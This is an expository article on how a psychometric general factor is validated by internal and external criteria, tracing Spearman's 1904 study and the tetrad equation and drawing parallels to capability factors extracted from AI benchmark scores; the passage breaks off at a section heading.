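# External and Internal Criteria for Validating a General Factor

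## Common factors, constructs and criteria

A general factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers posit to explain why scores on many different tests rise and fall together. Psychologists extracted the first one from school marks and simple mental tests at the start of the twentieth century, and many came to call it general intelligence. In the 2020s, researchers began to run the same kind of calculation on the scores of AI models, and some call the result general capability. Validating such a factor means giving grounds for its name. These grounds can be internal, based on the relations among the tests themselves, or external, such as a teacher's opinion of the pupils or their success in later work.

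### Correlation and reliability

Common factors are derived from correlation coefficients. A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To compute it, one restates each score as a distance from the group's mean in standard deviations, which makes tests with different scales comparable, then multiplies each person's two restated scores and averages the products over the group. People who score above the mean on both tests, or below it on both, raise this average, while people who score above it on one and below it on the other lower it. A coefficient of 0 means that the two tests have no linear relation. Because the calculation uses distances from the mean, the coefficient describes differences among the members of a group. If every pupil in a class had the same score, it could not be computed, however able the pupils were.

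Scores also contain error, because people guess, mishear or sleep badly the night before. Psychologists therefore treat a score as a true part plus a random error, and *Thinking thrice about sum scores* (Widaman and Revelle, 2022) defines reliability as the variance of the true part divided by the variance of the whole. Researchers can estimate it by giving the same test twice, or two equivalent forms of it, and correlating the results. Error in either of two tests weakens the correlation between them. The British psychologist Charles Spearman published a way to correct for this in 1904. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, credits that paper with introducing reliability theory. The method, now called the correction for attenuation, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two tests correlate at 0.42 and each has a reliability of 0.70,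 the corrected correlation is 0.42 / √(0.70 × 0.70) = 0.60. High reliability means only that a test gives consistent results, so a test of handwriting speed can be highly reliable without measuring reasoning.

A battery is a set of tests given to the same people, or a set of benchmarks (standard collections of tasks for AI systems) run on the same models. When every test in a battery correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Mental tests commonly show this pattern, and so do benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that all pairs among twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79.

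### Five tests and one factor

A small example makes it easiest to see how a single factor could produce such a pattern. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) made up a table of correlations among five mental tests. In the last test, cancellation, a person crosses out every instance of a given letter on a printed page. The final column, which is not in the original table, gives each test's loading (its correlation with the factor).

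| | Opposites | Completion | Memory | Discrimination | Cancellation | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | – | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Completion | 0.80 | – | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Memory | 0.60 | 0.48 | – | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Discrimination | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | – | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Cancellation | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.09 | – | 0.3 |

The loadings come from a simple model. Suppose that each person's score on each test, in standard units, has two parts:

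score on a test = (loading × g) + remainder

Here g is the person's value on the general factor, also in standard units, and it is the same for all five tests. The remainder belongs to one test only. It has no correlation with g or with the remainders of the other tests, and Spearman attributed it to a "specific factor". Now multiply the scores on two tests and average over the group, as the definition of correlation requires. Every term that contains a remainder averages to zero, the average of g × g is 1, and this is left:

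correlation between two tests = loading of one × loading of the other

The rule can also be used to calculate the loadings from the correlations. To find the loading for Completion, we multiply its correlations with Opposites and Memory, divide by the correlation between Opposites and Memory, and take the square root: √(0.80 × 0.48 / 0.60) = √0.64 = 0.8. The same steps give 1.0 for Opposites, 0.6 for Memory, and 0.3 each for Discrimination and Cancellation. These five loadings reproduce all ten correlations. For example, the correlation between Memory and Cancellation is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the correlation between Discrimination and Cancellation is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

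A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. For Memory this is 0.36, which leaves a remainder of 0.64. If Memory had a reliability of 0.90, the remainder would consist of 0.10 error variance and 0.54 reliable variance that the test shares with none of the other four. Opposites has no remainder because its loading is 1.0, a simplification in this invented example that does not occur in real tests.

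Positive correlations alone are not enough for this model. If the last correlation, between Discrimination and Cancellation, were 0.50 instead of 0.09, all the correlations would still be positive, but one factor could not account for them. The other correlations fix both tests' loadings at 0.3, which predicts a correlation of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The two tests must then have something in common that the other three lack, which Spearman and others called a group factor. The clearest real example he knew was a pair of cancellation tests that differed only in which letter people had to cross out. Spearman's test for whether one factor suffices, the tetrad equation, in effect checks whether the correlations are in the right proportions throughout the table.

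### Factor, component and average

Two other quantities are often given the same name as the common factor. One is a plain average, which weights the standardised scores equally. The other is the first principal component, a weighted sum whose weights give it the largest possible variance when their squares must add up to 1. For the five tests, these weights are 0.58, 0.54, 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27. Each test's correlations with the three quantities show how far the quantities differ.

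| | Common factor | First principal component | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Completion | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Memory | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Cancellation | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The component and the average both correlate more strongly with Discrimination and Cancellation than the factor does, because each contains every test's whole score, including the remainder, so a test correlates with them partly because it correlates with itself. For the same reason, the component's figures do not reproduce the original table. The product for Discrimination and Cancellation is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 0.19, but the correlation is 0.09. The component also accounts for more variance, 50 per cent of the total against 44 per cent for the factor, but the two percentages should not be compared directly because they measure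 different things. A large component, unlike a reproduced table, does not require a common factor, because every battery has a first component, even when its tests have nothing in common.

Published work on AI does not always distinguish the terms. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies principal component analysis to five benchmarks and 19 models, and labels the first component, which explains 90 per cent of the variance, the "G-factor". Zhu chose factor analysis over principal component analysis because components mix the variance that benchmarks share with the variance unique to each. A question about validity depends on separating the two.

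The factor has a practical drawback. A person's component score or average can be computed directly from the test scores, but their value on the factor has to be estimated, and Widaman and Revelle point out that the estimate is itself a weighted sum of tests that contain error. In the invented table, the plain average of all five tests correlates at 0.87 with the factor, which is lower than the correlation for Opposites alone, so Opposites would be the better measure of g. The average does better with many varied tests because, as Spearman explained, the specific factors more or less cancel one another and what remains approximates g. He used this argument to defend the already common practice of pooling miscellaneous tests into what he called a "hotchpot".

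An average can also be useful when no single factor fits. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, stress that classical test theory sets no limit on how many attributes a test measures. Each item could measure a different one, and the total would still have a reliability and might still predict something people care about. A good fit to one factor adds support for interpreting the total as the amount of a single attribute.

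### From loadings to a name

The calculation on the five tests gives five loadings but does not identify what the factor measures. It also does not determine which end of the factor is high, because reversing the sign of every loading leaves the product of any two loadings unchanged. Zhu orients each factor so that higher values mean more capable models, a sensible convention that the analyst has to supply.

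Naming a factor goes beyond describing its loadings, because the name refers to a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) extends the term to AI models and gives a capability as an example of an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Intelligence, anxiety and mathematical reasoning are all constructs in this sense.

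Cronbach and Meehl use an imagined case to show that the interpretation of a factor can change even when the tests that first defined it stay the same. An investigator builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Four of them (vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and finding similarities) correlate and give a very large first factor. The other three, which include reaction time and dividing a line in half, hardly load on any common factor. The investigator concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Further evidence supports this, since people with low scores also strike others as unable to express their ideas, and they misread complicated directions. Then a test in which people arrange blocks, with the instructions given in mime, turns out to load heavily on the same factor, and the verbal interpretation becomes suspect. It does so because the investigator has learned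 more about what else goes with the factor.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raises a similar doubt about AI models. Larger models tend to do better on nearly every test, so a factor or component extracted from their scores may largely reflect the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. An analyst who called it reasoning ability would then be mislabeling model size, and would need the parameter counts as well as the loadings to detect the mistake.

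### Internal and external criteria

An internal criterion is a standard of validity based on the relations among the tests in a battery. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone relied on such criteria for human abilities. In a passage that Cronbach and Meehl quote, he calls it obsolete to judge intelligence tests by their correlation with an outside criterion. His example was a test of what he called the second space factor. He argued that judges could not rate people reliably on so narrow an ability, which made their ratings worthless as a standard, so the tester had to rely on internal consistency. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses an internal criterion for AI models. Across 156 language models and ten benchmarks, it finds one factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance, on which every benchmark loads above 0.76. The paper presents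 this as strong evidence for a factor of "general capability".

Correlations among tests can show how much the tests have in common. How far they support a particular name for the common factor depends on the construct. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high correlations among the parts of a test support its validity only if the theory of the trait predicts them, and that high internal consistency can even lower validity. The choice of tests also matters. Spearman complained that test makers commonly tried out many tests and kept those that correlated best with the rest, which he compared to a wheat seller weeding the inferior grain out of a supposedly fair sample. A battery chosen this way will look coherent whatever the full range of abilities is like.

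An external criterion is a standard obtained independently of the battery. Cronbach and Meehl describe the usual procedure: give the test, obtain a separate measure on the same people, and correlate the two. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their schoolteachers' judgments. Cronbach and Meehl write that the scale would otherwise have been discarded, like reaction time and the other measures that earlier testers had tried. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the AI counterpart is performance in real deployment, so one would check whether models' benchmark scores predict how well the same models perform there.

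A test of prediction can still be internal. Zhu withholds one benchmark at a time and predicts the models' scores on it from the other eleven. Zhu classes this demanding test as internal because the withheld benchmark comes from the same leaderboard as the rest. The test does not show whether a model that scores well would also do well on separately assessed professional tasks.

An independent criterion can still be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl consider a psychiatrist who rates patients for rigidity, and four tests meant to measure it. They see no reason to treat the rating as the standard for the tests if all five measures correlate. The psychiatrist has seen only a sample of each patient's behaviour, as the tests have, and the fair conclusion is that all five reflect some common factor. A rating should serve as a standard only when there is separate reason to think it a good measure of the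 attribute. Without that, agreement between test and rating is welcome but leaves open whether either measures the attribute well.

### Three claims about a general factor

Someone who says that a battery measures general intelligence, or general capability, may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that one factor fits the scores. This means that a single column of loadings reproduces the table of correlations, apart from chance error from testing a limited number of people or models. Checking this requires no outside information. The invented table passes exactly, and the version with 0.50 in the last place fails.

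A further claim is that the factor measures the construct it is named after. Good model fit does not establish this, because the model would fit equally well if the factor had a different name. Supporting the claim requires evidence about which other variables are related to the factor and which are not.

The claim that the general factor is a single real cause means that one quantity in each person or model produces the scores, so changing it would change every test score in proportion to that test's loading. Correlations alone cannot settle whether this is true, because different arrangements of causes can produce the same correlation table.

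A factor can reflect a real cause and still be misnamed. If Kearns is right about model size, one factor may fit the scores well and may stand for something that does raise them, but "reasoning ability" would be the wrong name for it. There is more disagreement about whether a factor or a total score can measure a construct without being the effect of a single cause. Sijtsma and two colleagues hold that sum scores are ultimately valuable because they predict events and behaviour that matter in practice, which does not require a common cause. Yet Denny Borsboom, one of those colleagues, had argued earlier that for a realist about measurement, a sum score measures an attribute only if that attribute is the common cause of the responses. An employer can therefore use a total score to predict which applicants will do the job well and stay neutral about causes, but a realist of this kind who calls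 the score a measure of intelligence is committed to intelligence being the common cause of the responses.

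## Spearman's use of teachers' gradings and school marks

The study that introduced the general factor began with an external criterion. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) asked whether simple laboratory tests were related to the intelligence people show in ordinary life, so he needed a separate estimate of that intelligence for the people he tested. He took his estimates from school examinations, a teacher and two village children. By the end of the paper, he had merged them into the general factor and used the factor to grade the estimates.

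Psychologists had been looking for such a connection for some years. In 1890, Francis Galton suggested comparing laboratory measurements with an independent estimate of a person's powers, and several researchers then compared children's test results with their teachers' opinions. Others, such as Bourdon in France, compared tests only with one another. The findings conflicted. A study at Columbia University, which Spearman considered the most important in many respects, produced almost entirely negative results. The average correlation between its laboratory tests and students' course grades was only 0.06.

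Spearman blamed the methods. At Columbia, assistants had given each student 22 tests, measured the student's head and recorded the shape of the nose and ears, all within 45 minutes. Measurements made that quickly contain so much error that a real relation can disappear. He also complained that researchers had mixed children of very different ages and had almost never calculated how large a correlation chance alone could produce.

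### Four estimates of intelligence

Spearman collected four estimates of what could reasonably be called intelligence, rather than deciding in advance which mental activity deserved the name. The simplest was a boy's place in school, based on examinations in subjects such as Latin, Greek and mathematics. This shows present proficiency, which depends heavily on age, so Spearman made another estimate by comparing each boy's examination rank with his rank in age. A boy who was 20th in the examinations and 22nd in age was two places ahead of his age rank, so he was placed just above a boy who was 15th in the examinations and 16th in age. Spearman took the corrected order to represent native capacity, but the comparison doesn't show that the capacity is native, since good early teaching would also put a boy ahead of his age.

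The other two estimates were personal impressions. One was a teacher's ranking of the pupils for brightness. Teachers often said at first that they could not rank a whole school, so Spearman asked for the brightest pupil, then the brightest of those remaining, and so on until the list was complete. For the last estimate, he asked the oldest child in the village school to rank the rest in the same way for sharpness and common sense outside school. As she left his house, the second-oldest came in to make a separate list. Neither child had known beforehand what he wanted. The rector's wife began a third list but did not know all the children well enough to finish it.

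Spearman separated the question of how reliably any such estimate measures its intended form of intelligence from the question of "the claims of the said form of intelligence to merit the name". He insisted that his experiments had to settle the first question, but thought they might or might not throw light on the second.

### The village school

The main village experiment covered the 24 oldest children, aged ten to thirteen, at a school in Berkshire. Each child came to Spearman's house on three different days for a fifteen-minute test of one sense. In the pitch test, Spearman plucked a monochord, a single-stringed instrument, and asked which of two notes was higher. In the other two tests, the child compared grey cards of slightly different darkness and identical-looking cartridges of different weights. Spearman looked for the smallest difference at which the child gave about eight right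 answers out of ten, then ranked the children on each sense. He correlated these rankings with the two common-sense lists and the teacher's list.

| | Pitch | Light | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, list A | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Common sense, list B | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Cleverness in school | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The judges ranked the children by their behaviour in and out of school, and Spearman ranked them by their answers about notes, cards and weights. All nine correlations between the two sets of rankings are positive, and they average 0.38, which is external evidence of the usual kind.

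Spearman was too confident about how strongly thresholds and gradings were related. He gave the average of the nine correlations, 0.38, a probable error (the distance within which half of all chance deviations fall) of about 0.02, and concluded that chance could not account for the result. However, Testa and Brandes (2024), in *On Charles Spearman's 1904 work, "'General Intelligence,' Objectively Determined and Measured"*, simulated unrelated scores for 24 people and found that the correlations between them had a standard deviation of about 0.21. The nine correlations are also not independent, because they come from the same children and from rankings that resemble one another. Given the degree of resemblance Spearman reported, the average of nine such correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 if thresholds and gradings were unrelated. The observed average is about three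 times that, so a real connection is likely, but its size is uncertain.

Another weakness of the gradings was that older children tended to be ranked higher, although Spearman had asked his judges to ignore age and they expected no difficulty with this. After correction for error, the correlation between age and the intelligence rankings was 0.42. Spearman thought that either age had influenced the judges without their noticing, or children's intelligence declined for a while at around eleven.

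Two further series had less favourable conditions. Spearman tested the next 36 village children for pitch in a group, and the schoolmaster sorted the older ones into three classes by intelligence. The correlation was −0.25, so the less intelligent children appeared to hear better. Age was related to both measures, in opposite directions, and correcting for age and measurement error changed the figure to +0.41. The raw correlation had a probable error of 0.18, so the series established little except that mixing ages can distort a correlation.

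In the other series, 23 boys at a preparatory school passed the cards and weights around a room. The masters left after the first few minutes, and some boys tried hard while others plainly did not. Light and weight discrimination correlated with school place at only 0.13 and 0.12. Spearman inferred that zeal could not explain the link between discrimination and intelligence, because the link almost vanished when the boys differed greatly in zeal. The inference is weak because careless work also adds error, which lowers correlations.

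### The preparatory school

Spearman also tested 33 boys at the preparatory school for pitch, this time with several masters in the room. His criterion was also more consistent. Examination papers in the same subject correlated with each other at an average of 0.86, whereas the two village children's lists had correlated at 0.64. After correction for age, the boys' places in classics, French, English and mathematics correlated with pitch discrimination at an average of 0.51.

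Musical training improves pitch discrimination, so Spearman wanted to compare boys with similar practice. The 22 boys who were taking music lessons had a median threshold of 2.3 vibrations per second, against 5 for the rest. He dropped the 11 boys who were not taking lessons, and the average correlation rose to 0.57 for the other 22. Their pitch discrimination correlated 0.68 with their overall school place, the largest correlation he directly observed between a sensory test and a measure of intelligence.

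### From 0.38 to 1

Spearman's most ambitious claim came from a second use of the village average of 0.38. He had first corrected it for attenuation in something like the ordinary way. The only duplicate measurements he had were the two common-sense lists, which correlated at 0.64, so he assumed that the teacher's list and all three sensory tests were equally reliable:

0.38 / √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.59

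Spearman reports an estimate of 0.60 for the correlation between a single sense and a single grading if both were free of error. A more cautious method gave 0.54, and after adjusting for age and practice he settled on 0.58.

He then asked how closely the element common to the gradings matched the element common to the senses. For this he replaced both reliabilities. In place of the reliability of a grading he used the average correlation between the two kinds of grading, common sense and cleverness, which was 0.55. In place of the reliability of a sensory test he used the average correlation among pitch, light and weight, which was 0.25:

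0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) = 0.38 / 0.371 = 1.02

Spearman reported a value of 1.01. He checked this with a second formula, based on the correlations between pooled rankings, and got 1.04 and 0.96 from two ways of pooling. He called the common elements "General Intelligence" and "General Discrimination" and concluded that they coincide completely.

Both calculations use the same raw correlation but treat different things as error. In the first, error is what would change if Spearman repeated the same measurement. In the second, a child's good ear for pitch also counts as error if it does not extend to light and weight, however consistently the child shows it. So does anything a teacher notices in the classroom that other children do not notice outside it. Spearman accepted this and wrote that one could regard influences specific to one set of measurements as "merely so many sources of observational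 error". Revelle sees the beginnings of factor analysis in this correction within each domain. Deary (2002), in *g and Cognitive Elements of Information Processing*, is more reserved, describing the observed correlations as small to medium and the value near 1 as Spearman's speculation.

The preparatory school gave a similar result. Spearman could not use light and weight there, so he paired pitch with a ranking of the boys' musical ability, which he regarded as a mainly sensory talent. Pitch and music correlated at 0.40, the four school subjects correlated with one another at an average of 0.71, and the average correlation between the two sets was 0.56. The same calculation gives 1.05, although Spearman printed 1.04. His other formula gave 0.96.

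He also tested the reasoning in a shooting experiment. A man and a woman each shot repeatedly at a target of numbered bands, aiming at the same series of numbers. The man's sets of hits correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, so the formula correctly showed that they had aimed at the same bands. Spearman knew what the bands were in this experiment because he had chosen them, whereas in the schools he had only the equivalent of the hits.

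### What a ratio near 1 shows

The one-factor model explains why the ratio comes out near 1. Suppose that two gradings have loadings of 0.6 and 0.8 on a factor, and two sensory tests have loadings of 0.3 and 0.5 on the same factor. Each correlation is the product of two loadings:

- The two gradings correlate at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
- The two sensory tests correlate at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.
- The four correlations between a grading and a sensory test are 0.18, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.40, which average 0.28.

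The ratio is then 0.28 / √(0.48 × 0.15) = 1.04. It would be exactly 1 if the loadings within each pair were equal, and unequal loadings make it slightly higher, so a result a little above 1 does not imply an arithmetic mistake.

The calculation uses only the loadings, so its result doesn't depend on what the factor is. If the gradings and the sensory tests were correlated only because the children differed in health, or in how comfortable they felt with a stranger's questions, the ratio would still be close to 1.

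A different pattern of correlations would give a different answer, so the ratio does test something. If the gradings shared one factor and the senses shared another, and these two factors correlated at 0.5, the average correlation between the sets would fall to 0.14 and the ratio to 0.52. Spearman found a real case of this kind at the preparatory school. He compared two Latin exercises, translation and grammar, with two French ones, prose and dictation:

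0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86

Each language has a group factor of its own. Spearman also tried twelve randomly chosen pairs of groups of measures and obtained an average ratio of 1.00, with a mean deviation of 0.05. He took such results to mean that all branches of intellectual activity share a single common function, and that only closely similar branches share anything else. If his figures are right, they support the claim that one factor fits the scores.

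The gradings do much less to support calling the factor intelligence. At the start of the study, they were a standard external to the sensory tests. Once a single factor accounts for what the gradings and the thresholds have in common, the gradings, like the thresholds, are indicators of that factor. Showing that the factor is intelligence then requires separate grounds for thinking that the judges were responding to intelligence when they agreed. Testa and Brandes make the related point that the teachers' rankings might be reasonably reliable but could still reflect the teachers' biases.

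The gradings lend the name "intelligence" some plausibility. If the factor had been common only to tests of pitch, light and weight, there would have been little reason to call it intelligence. Spearman's factor also included what a teacher meant by cleverness and what two children meant by common sense, both of which are close to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. This support comes from the meaning of those judgments, and the ratio of 1 adds nothing to it.

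### Grading the gradings

The 22 boys with music lessons supplied the table in which Spearman showed the pattern most fully.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
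| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

The correlations in the table decrease almost without exception towards the right and the bottom, a pattern Spearman called a hierarchy. One factor fits them well. Loadings of 0.96, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.65, in row order, reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.06. The examinations had been the criterion for the pitch test, but here they are four of the six measures, and the one-factor model treats all six alike.

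Spearman next estimated how strongly each activity would correlate with General Intelligence if it could be measured without error. He called the square of this correlation the activity's saturation, the share of its variance that the common factor accounts for.

| Activity | School | Correlation with General Intelligence | Saturation (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | Preparatory | 0.99 | 99 |
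| Common sense | Village | 0.98 | 96 |
| Pitch discrimination | Preparatory | 0.94 | 89 |
| French | Preparatory | 0.92 | 84 |
| Cleverness | Village | 0.90 | 81 |
| English | Preparatory | 0.90 | 81 |
| Mathematics | Preparatory | 0.86 | 74 |
| Pitch discrimination | Village | 0.72 | 52 |
| Music | Preparatory | 0.70 | 49 |
| Light discrimination | Village | 0.57 | 32 |
| Weight discrimination | Village | 0.44 | 19 |

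"Cleverness" here means whatever causes a teacher to regard a child as clever. So the teacher's judgment, which Spearman had first used as one of the standards for assessing the sensory tests, was itself given a score of 0.90, slightly below the 0.94 for telling two notes apart.

Spearman added that in practice a teacher's impression of a child's brightness is a less reliable sign than the child's rank in the arithmetic class, and that a few minutes with a monochord are almost as good as either. His own figures illustrate this comparison. A measurement's expected correlation with General Intelligence is its error-free correlation multiplied by the square root of its reliability. For mathematics examinations, with a reliability of 0.88, this is 0.86 × √0.88 = 0.81. For the teacher's ranking, at the assumed reliability of 0.64, it is 0.90 × √0.64 = 0.72, and for pitch at the preparatory school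 it is 0.94 × √0.64 = 0.75.

This comparison is useful only to someone who already accepts that the factor is intelligence. Suppose a teacher considers one child highly intelligent despite poor marks and a dull ear. Under Spearman's scheme, the disagreement lowers the teacher's score as a judge but can never count against the factor. He hoped to rank school examinations in the same way, by how accurately they measured General Intelligence. He also wanted to know how much General Intelligence mattered for commanding troops or governing provinces. That would have required a new external criterion, but he had no data on such work.

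Spearman was more careful about the factor's nature than about its existence. He called his terms provisional and left the psychological character of the common function for later work. But he wrote that there "really exists" something that might be called General Intelligence, a conclusion that Testa and Brandes think he reached too quickly.

### Small samples and assumed reliabilities

The village ratio was calculated from 24 children, and the table of six measures from 22 boys. With so few children, the ratio is very sensitive to the correlations used to compute it, especially the average correlation of 0.25 among the senses. If that average had been 0.13, the ratio would have been 1.42, and if it had been 0.37, the ratio would have been 0.84. Chance could easily shift the average that much in a group of 24 children.

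The average also hides wide variation. Spearman printed every village child's thresholds and ranks, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The rank correlation is 0.41 between pitch and weight, 0.30 between light and weight, and almost exactly zero between pitch and light, for an average of 0.23. A single factor running through all the senses should make pitch and light correlate too. With such a small sample, both the missing correlation and the ratio's closeness to 1 may be due to chance.

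Most of the printed figures for pitch and light are correct when recalculated in this way, but some of those for weight are not. Weight discrimination correlates at 0.31 with list A for common sense, where Spearman printed 0.38, and at 0.45 with the teacher's ranking, where he printed 0.37. The two differences nearly cancel out, so the overall average of 0.38 hardly changes.

Spearman never gave the sensory tests twice. He assumed their reliability was 0.64, a figure he took from the agreement between two village children about their schoolmates' common sense. He used it even for the pitch test at the preparatory school, where he corrected the correlation with overall school place from 0.68 to 0.87. If the pitch test's reliability had been 0.90, the corrected value would have been 0.74. Spearman admitted that the reliability of his sensory tests was the one quantity in this calculation he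 could not depend on. He argued that the true figure could not differ much from his assumption, partly because the rest of his results fitted together well.

### Later tests of the sensory claim

Spearman's claim concerned what several sensory tests have in common, so a low correlation between one sensory test and an intelligence test does not refute it. Tsukahara, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control*, report that psychologists dropped the subject after his paper and took it up again only around the 1980s. The new studies found correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 between single sensory tasks and measures of intelligence, about the range Spearman had observed in the village.

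Deary, Bell and colleagues (2004), in *Sensory discrimination and intelligence*, carried out the first direct test of Spearman's claim about common elements, a century after he made it. They studied schoolchildren similar to his and fitted a structural equation model, which estimates common factors and the correlations between them at the same time. General intelligence and general discrimination correlated at 0.92. In their reanalysis of data from Acton and Schroeder (2001), the correlation was 0.68 in both men and women. They considered this some confirmation of Spearman's hypothesis but said the association still needed to be replicated and explained.

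Squaring the two correlations gives a shared variance of about 85 per cent in the schoolchildren and about 46 per cent in the Acton and Schroeder data. Tsukahara and colleagues give a range of 0.61 to 0.95 for studies that estimate the correlation between factors. These studies show a considerably stronger connection than single tests suggest, but they do not show that the two factors are always the same.

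Tsukahara and colleagues also tried to explain the connection. In the first of their two studies, 331 adults judged the length of lines, the size of circles, and the loudness and pitch of tones. They also took tests of reasoning, working memory (holding information in mind while doing something else) and attention control (keeping attention on a goal and resisting distraction). In both studies, attention control fully accounted for the statistical relation between sensory discrimination and the other abilities. The researchers suggest that a listener comparing two tones has to keep the first in mind while attending to the second. Models of this kind cannot prove causation, but if the explanation is right, a low pitch threshold depends on attention control as well as hearing, and "General Discrimination" was a poor name for what Spearman's sensory tests had in common.

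## Defining the factor by what the tests share

In 1904, Spearman used the judgments of teachers and schoolchildren to name his factor. By 1927, when he published *The Abilities of Man*, he had a definition that did not rely on anyone's judgment of intelligence. He identified g as whatever is common to a set of tests whose correlations satisfy a particular equation. This is the internal criterion in its strictest form, since a person can apply it using only the table of correlations, without knowing what the tests contain.

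### The tetrad equation

The equation involves four tests at a time. Call them a, b, p and q, and write r(ap) for the correlation between a and p. In the one-factor model, every correlation is the product of two loadings, so multiplying r(ap) by r(bq) brings in all four loadings:

r(ap) × r(bq) = (loading of a × loading of p) × (loading of b × loading of q)

Exchanging p and q gives r(aq) × r(bp), which contains the same four loadings in a different order. The two products must therefore be equal:

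r(ap) × r(bq) − r(aq) × r(bp) = 0

Spearman called this the tetrad equation and its left side the tetrad difference. In his invented table of five tests, if a is Opposites, b is Discrimination, p is Completion and q is Cancellation, the tetrad difference is 0.80 × 0.09 − 0.30 × 0.24 = 0. If the correlation between Discrimination and Cancellation were 0.50 instead of 0.09, the tetrad difference would be 0.33.

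Researchers can check the equation without estimating any loadings, but the work grows quickly with the number of tests. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, counts 630 tetrad differences for ten tests and 14,535 for twenty.

Spearman also proves the converse. If the equation holds throughout a table, every score can be split into a part due to g and a specific part, with the specific parts unrelated to g and to one another. There is an exception, which Thomson calls the Heywood case. If a test correlates at 0.8 and 0.7 with two others that correlate at only 0.5 with each other, its loading comes out as √(0.8 × 0.7 / 0.5) = 1.06, which is impossible because the loading is a correlation and cannot exceed 1.

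The theorem shows that such a split is possible, but not that a single thing produced the scores. Spearman accepted that g could be a mixture. If all the tests depended on ability and zeal in the same ratio, g would contain both and the equation would still hold. He compared this to a man with one income in pounds and another in francs, who can pay equally well in either as long as the exchange rate is the same everywhere. If some tests depended more on zeal and others more on ability, the equation would fail.

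Real tetrad differences are never all exactly zero, because researchers test a limited number of people. Researchers therefore have to check whether the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and in a small group chance can produce large differences. Thomson gives an example with 50 people in which two tests correlate at 0.56 although their loadings imply 0.42. The gap is within the range of chance, but mainly because that range is so wide. Thomson argues more generally that scores that pass the check are compatible with one common factor, but that other explanations are still possible.

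### A definition by site

Spearman described his definition of g as one "by site rather than by nature". The tetrad equation identifies g as a magnitude, the part common to all the tests, but leaves open what it measures. Similarly, a gambler who puts a stake on the back of a face-down card has picked out exactly one card without knowing which it is.

Spearman insisted on the difference between defining a word and making a "statement about" the thing. The claim that a neuron serves to integrate the body's reactions is a statement about neurons, and it informs only someone who already knows which things are neurons. A definition would be that a neuron is a nerve cell with all its processes. Spearman thought that most accounts of intelligence, such as "conscious adaptation to new situations", were statements that people had mistaken for definitions. Fourteen leading American testers had described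 intelligence at a symposium, and almost all their descriptions differed widely.

He applied the same rule to himself. If research eventually showed that g measures something one could suitably call intelligence, that would still be a statement about g. He wrote that even a complete proof that g exists would not indicate its nature. He considered candidates including attention, effort of will, facility with words, schooling and the blood supply to the brain. He preferred a kind of mental energy, but presented this as a hypothesis. In the book's last chapter, he called the advantage of attaching the label "intelligence" to g "at least dubious".

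This definition protects g from disputes about the meaning of intelligence. Its weakness is that it defines g by its place in a particular table of correlations, so a different table might have a different g. Spearman answered with the empirical claim, tentative at first, that the same g enters into every intellectual ability. If so, it matters little which tests a researcher starts from.

### The highest common factor

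The highest common factor in arithmetic is defined in a similar way, as the largest whole number that divides every number in a list. For 12, 18 and 30 it is 6, but adding 35 to the list reduces it to 1. For 18, 36 and 54, which have more in common, it is 18. The answer is exact in each case, but it depends on the whole list and is not a fundamental property of any one number in it.

A general factor likewise belongs to a battery, but it differs from a highest common factor in two ways. First, if a test that correlates with none of the others is added, it has a loading of zero and the other loadings stay the same. The factor remains but is no longer general, because one test does not load on it. Second, an extracted factor can include something that only some of the tests share, which causes more trouble in practice. The highest common factor of 12, 18 and 35, by contrast, excludes any divisor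 that only 12 and 18 share.

### How the choice of tests shapes the factor

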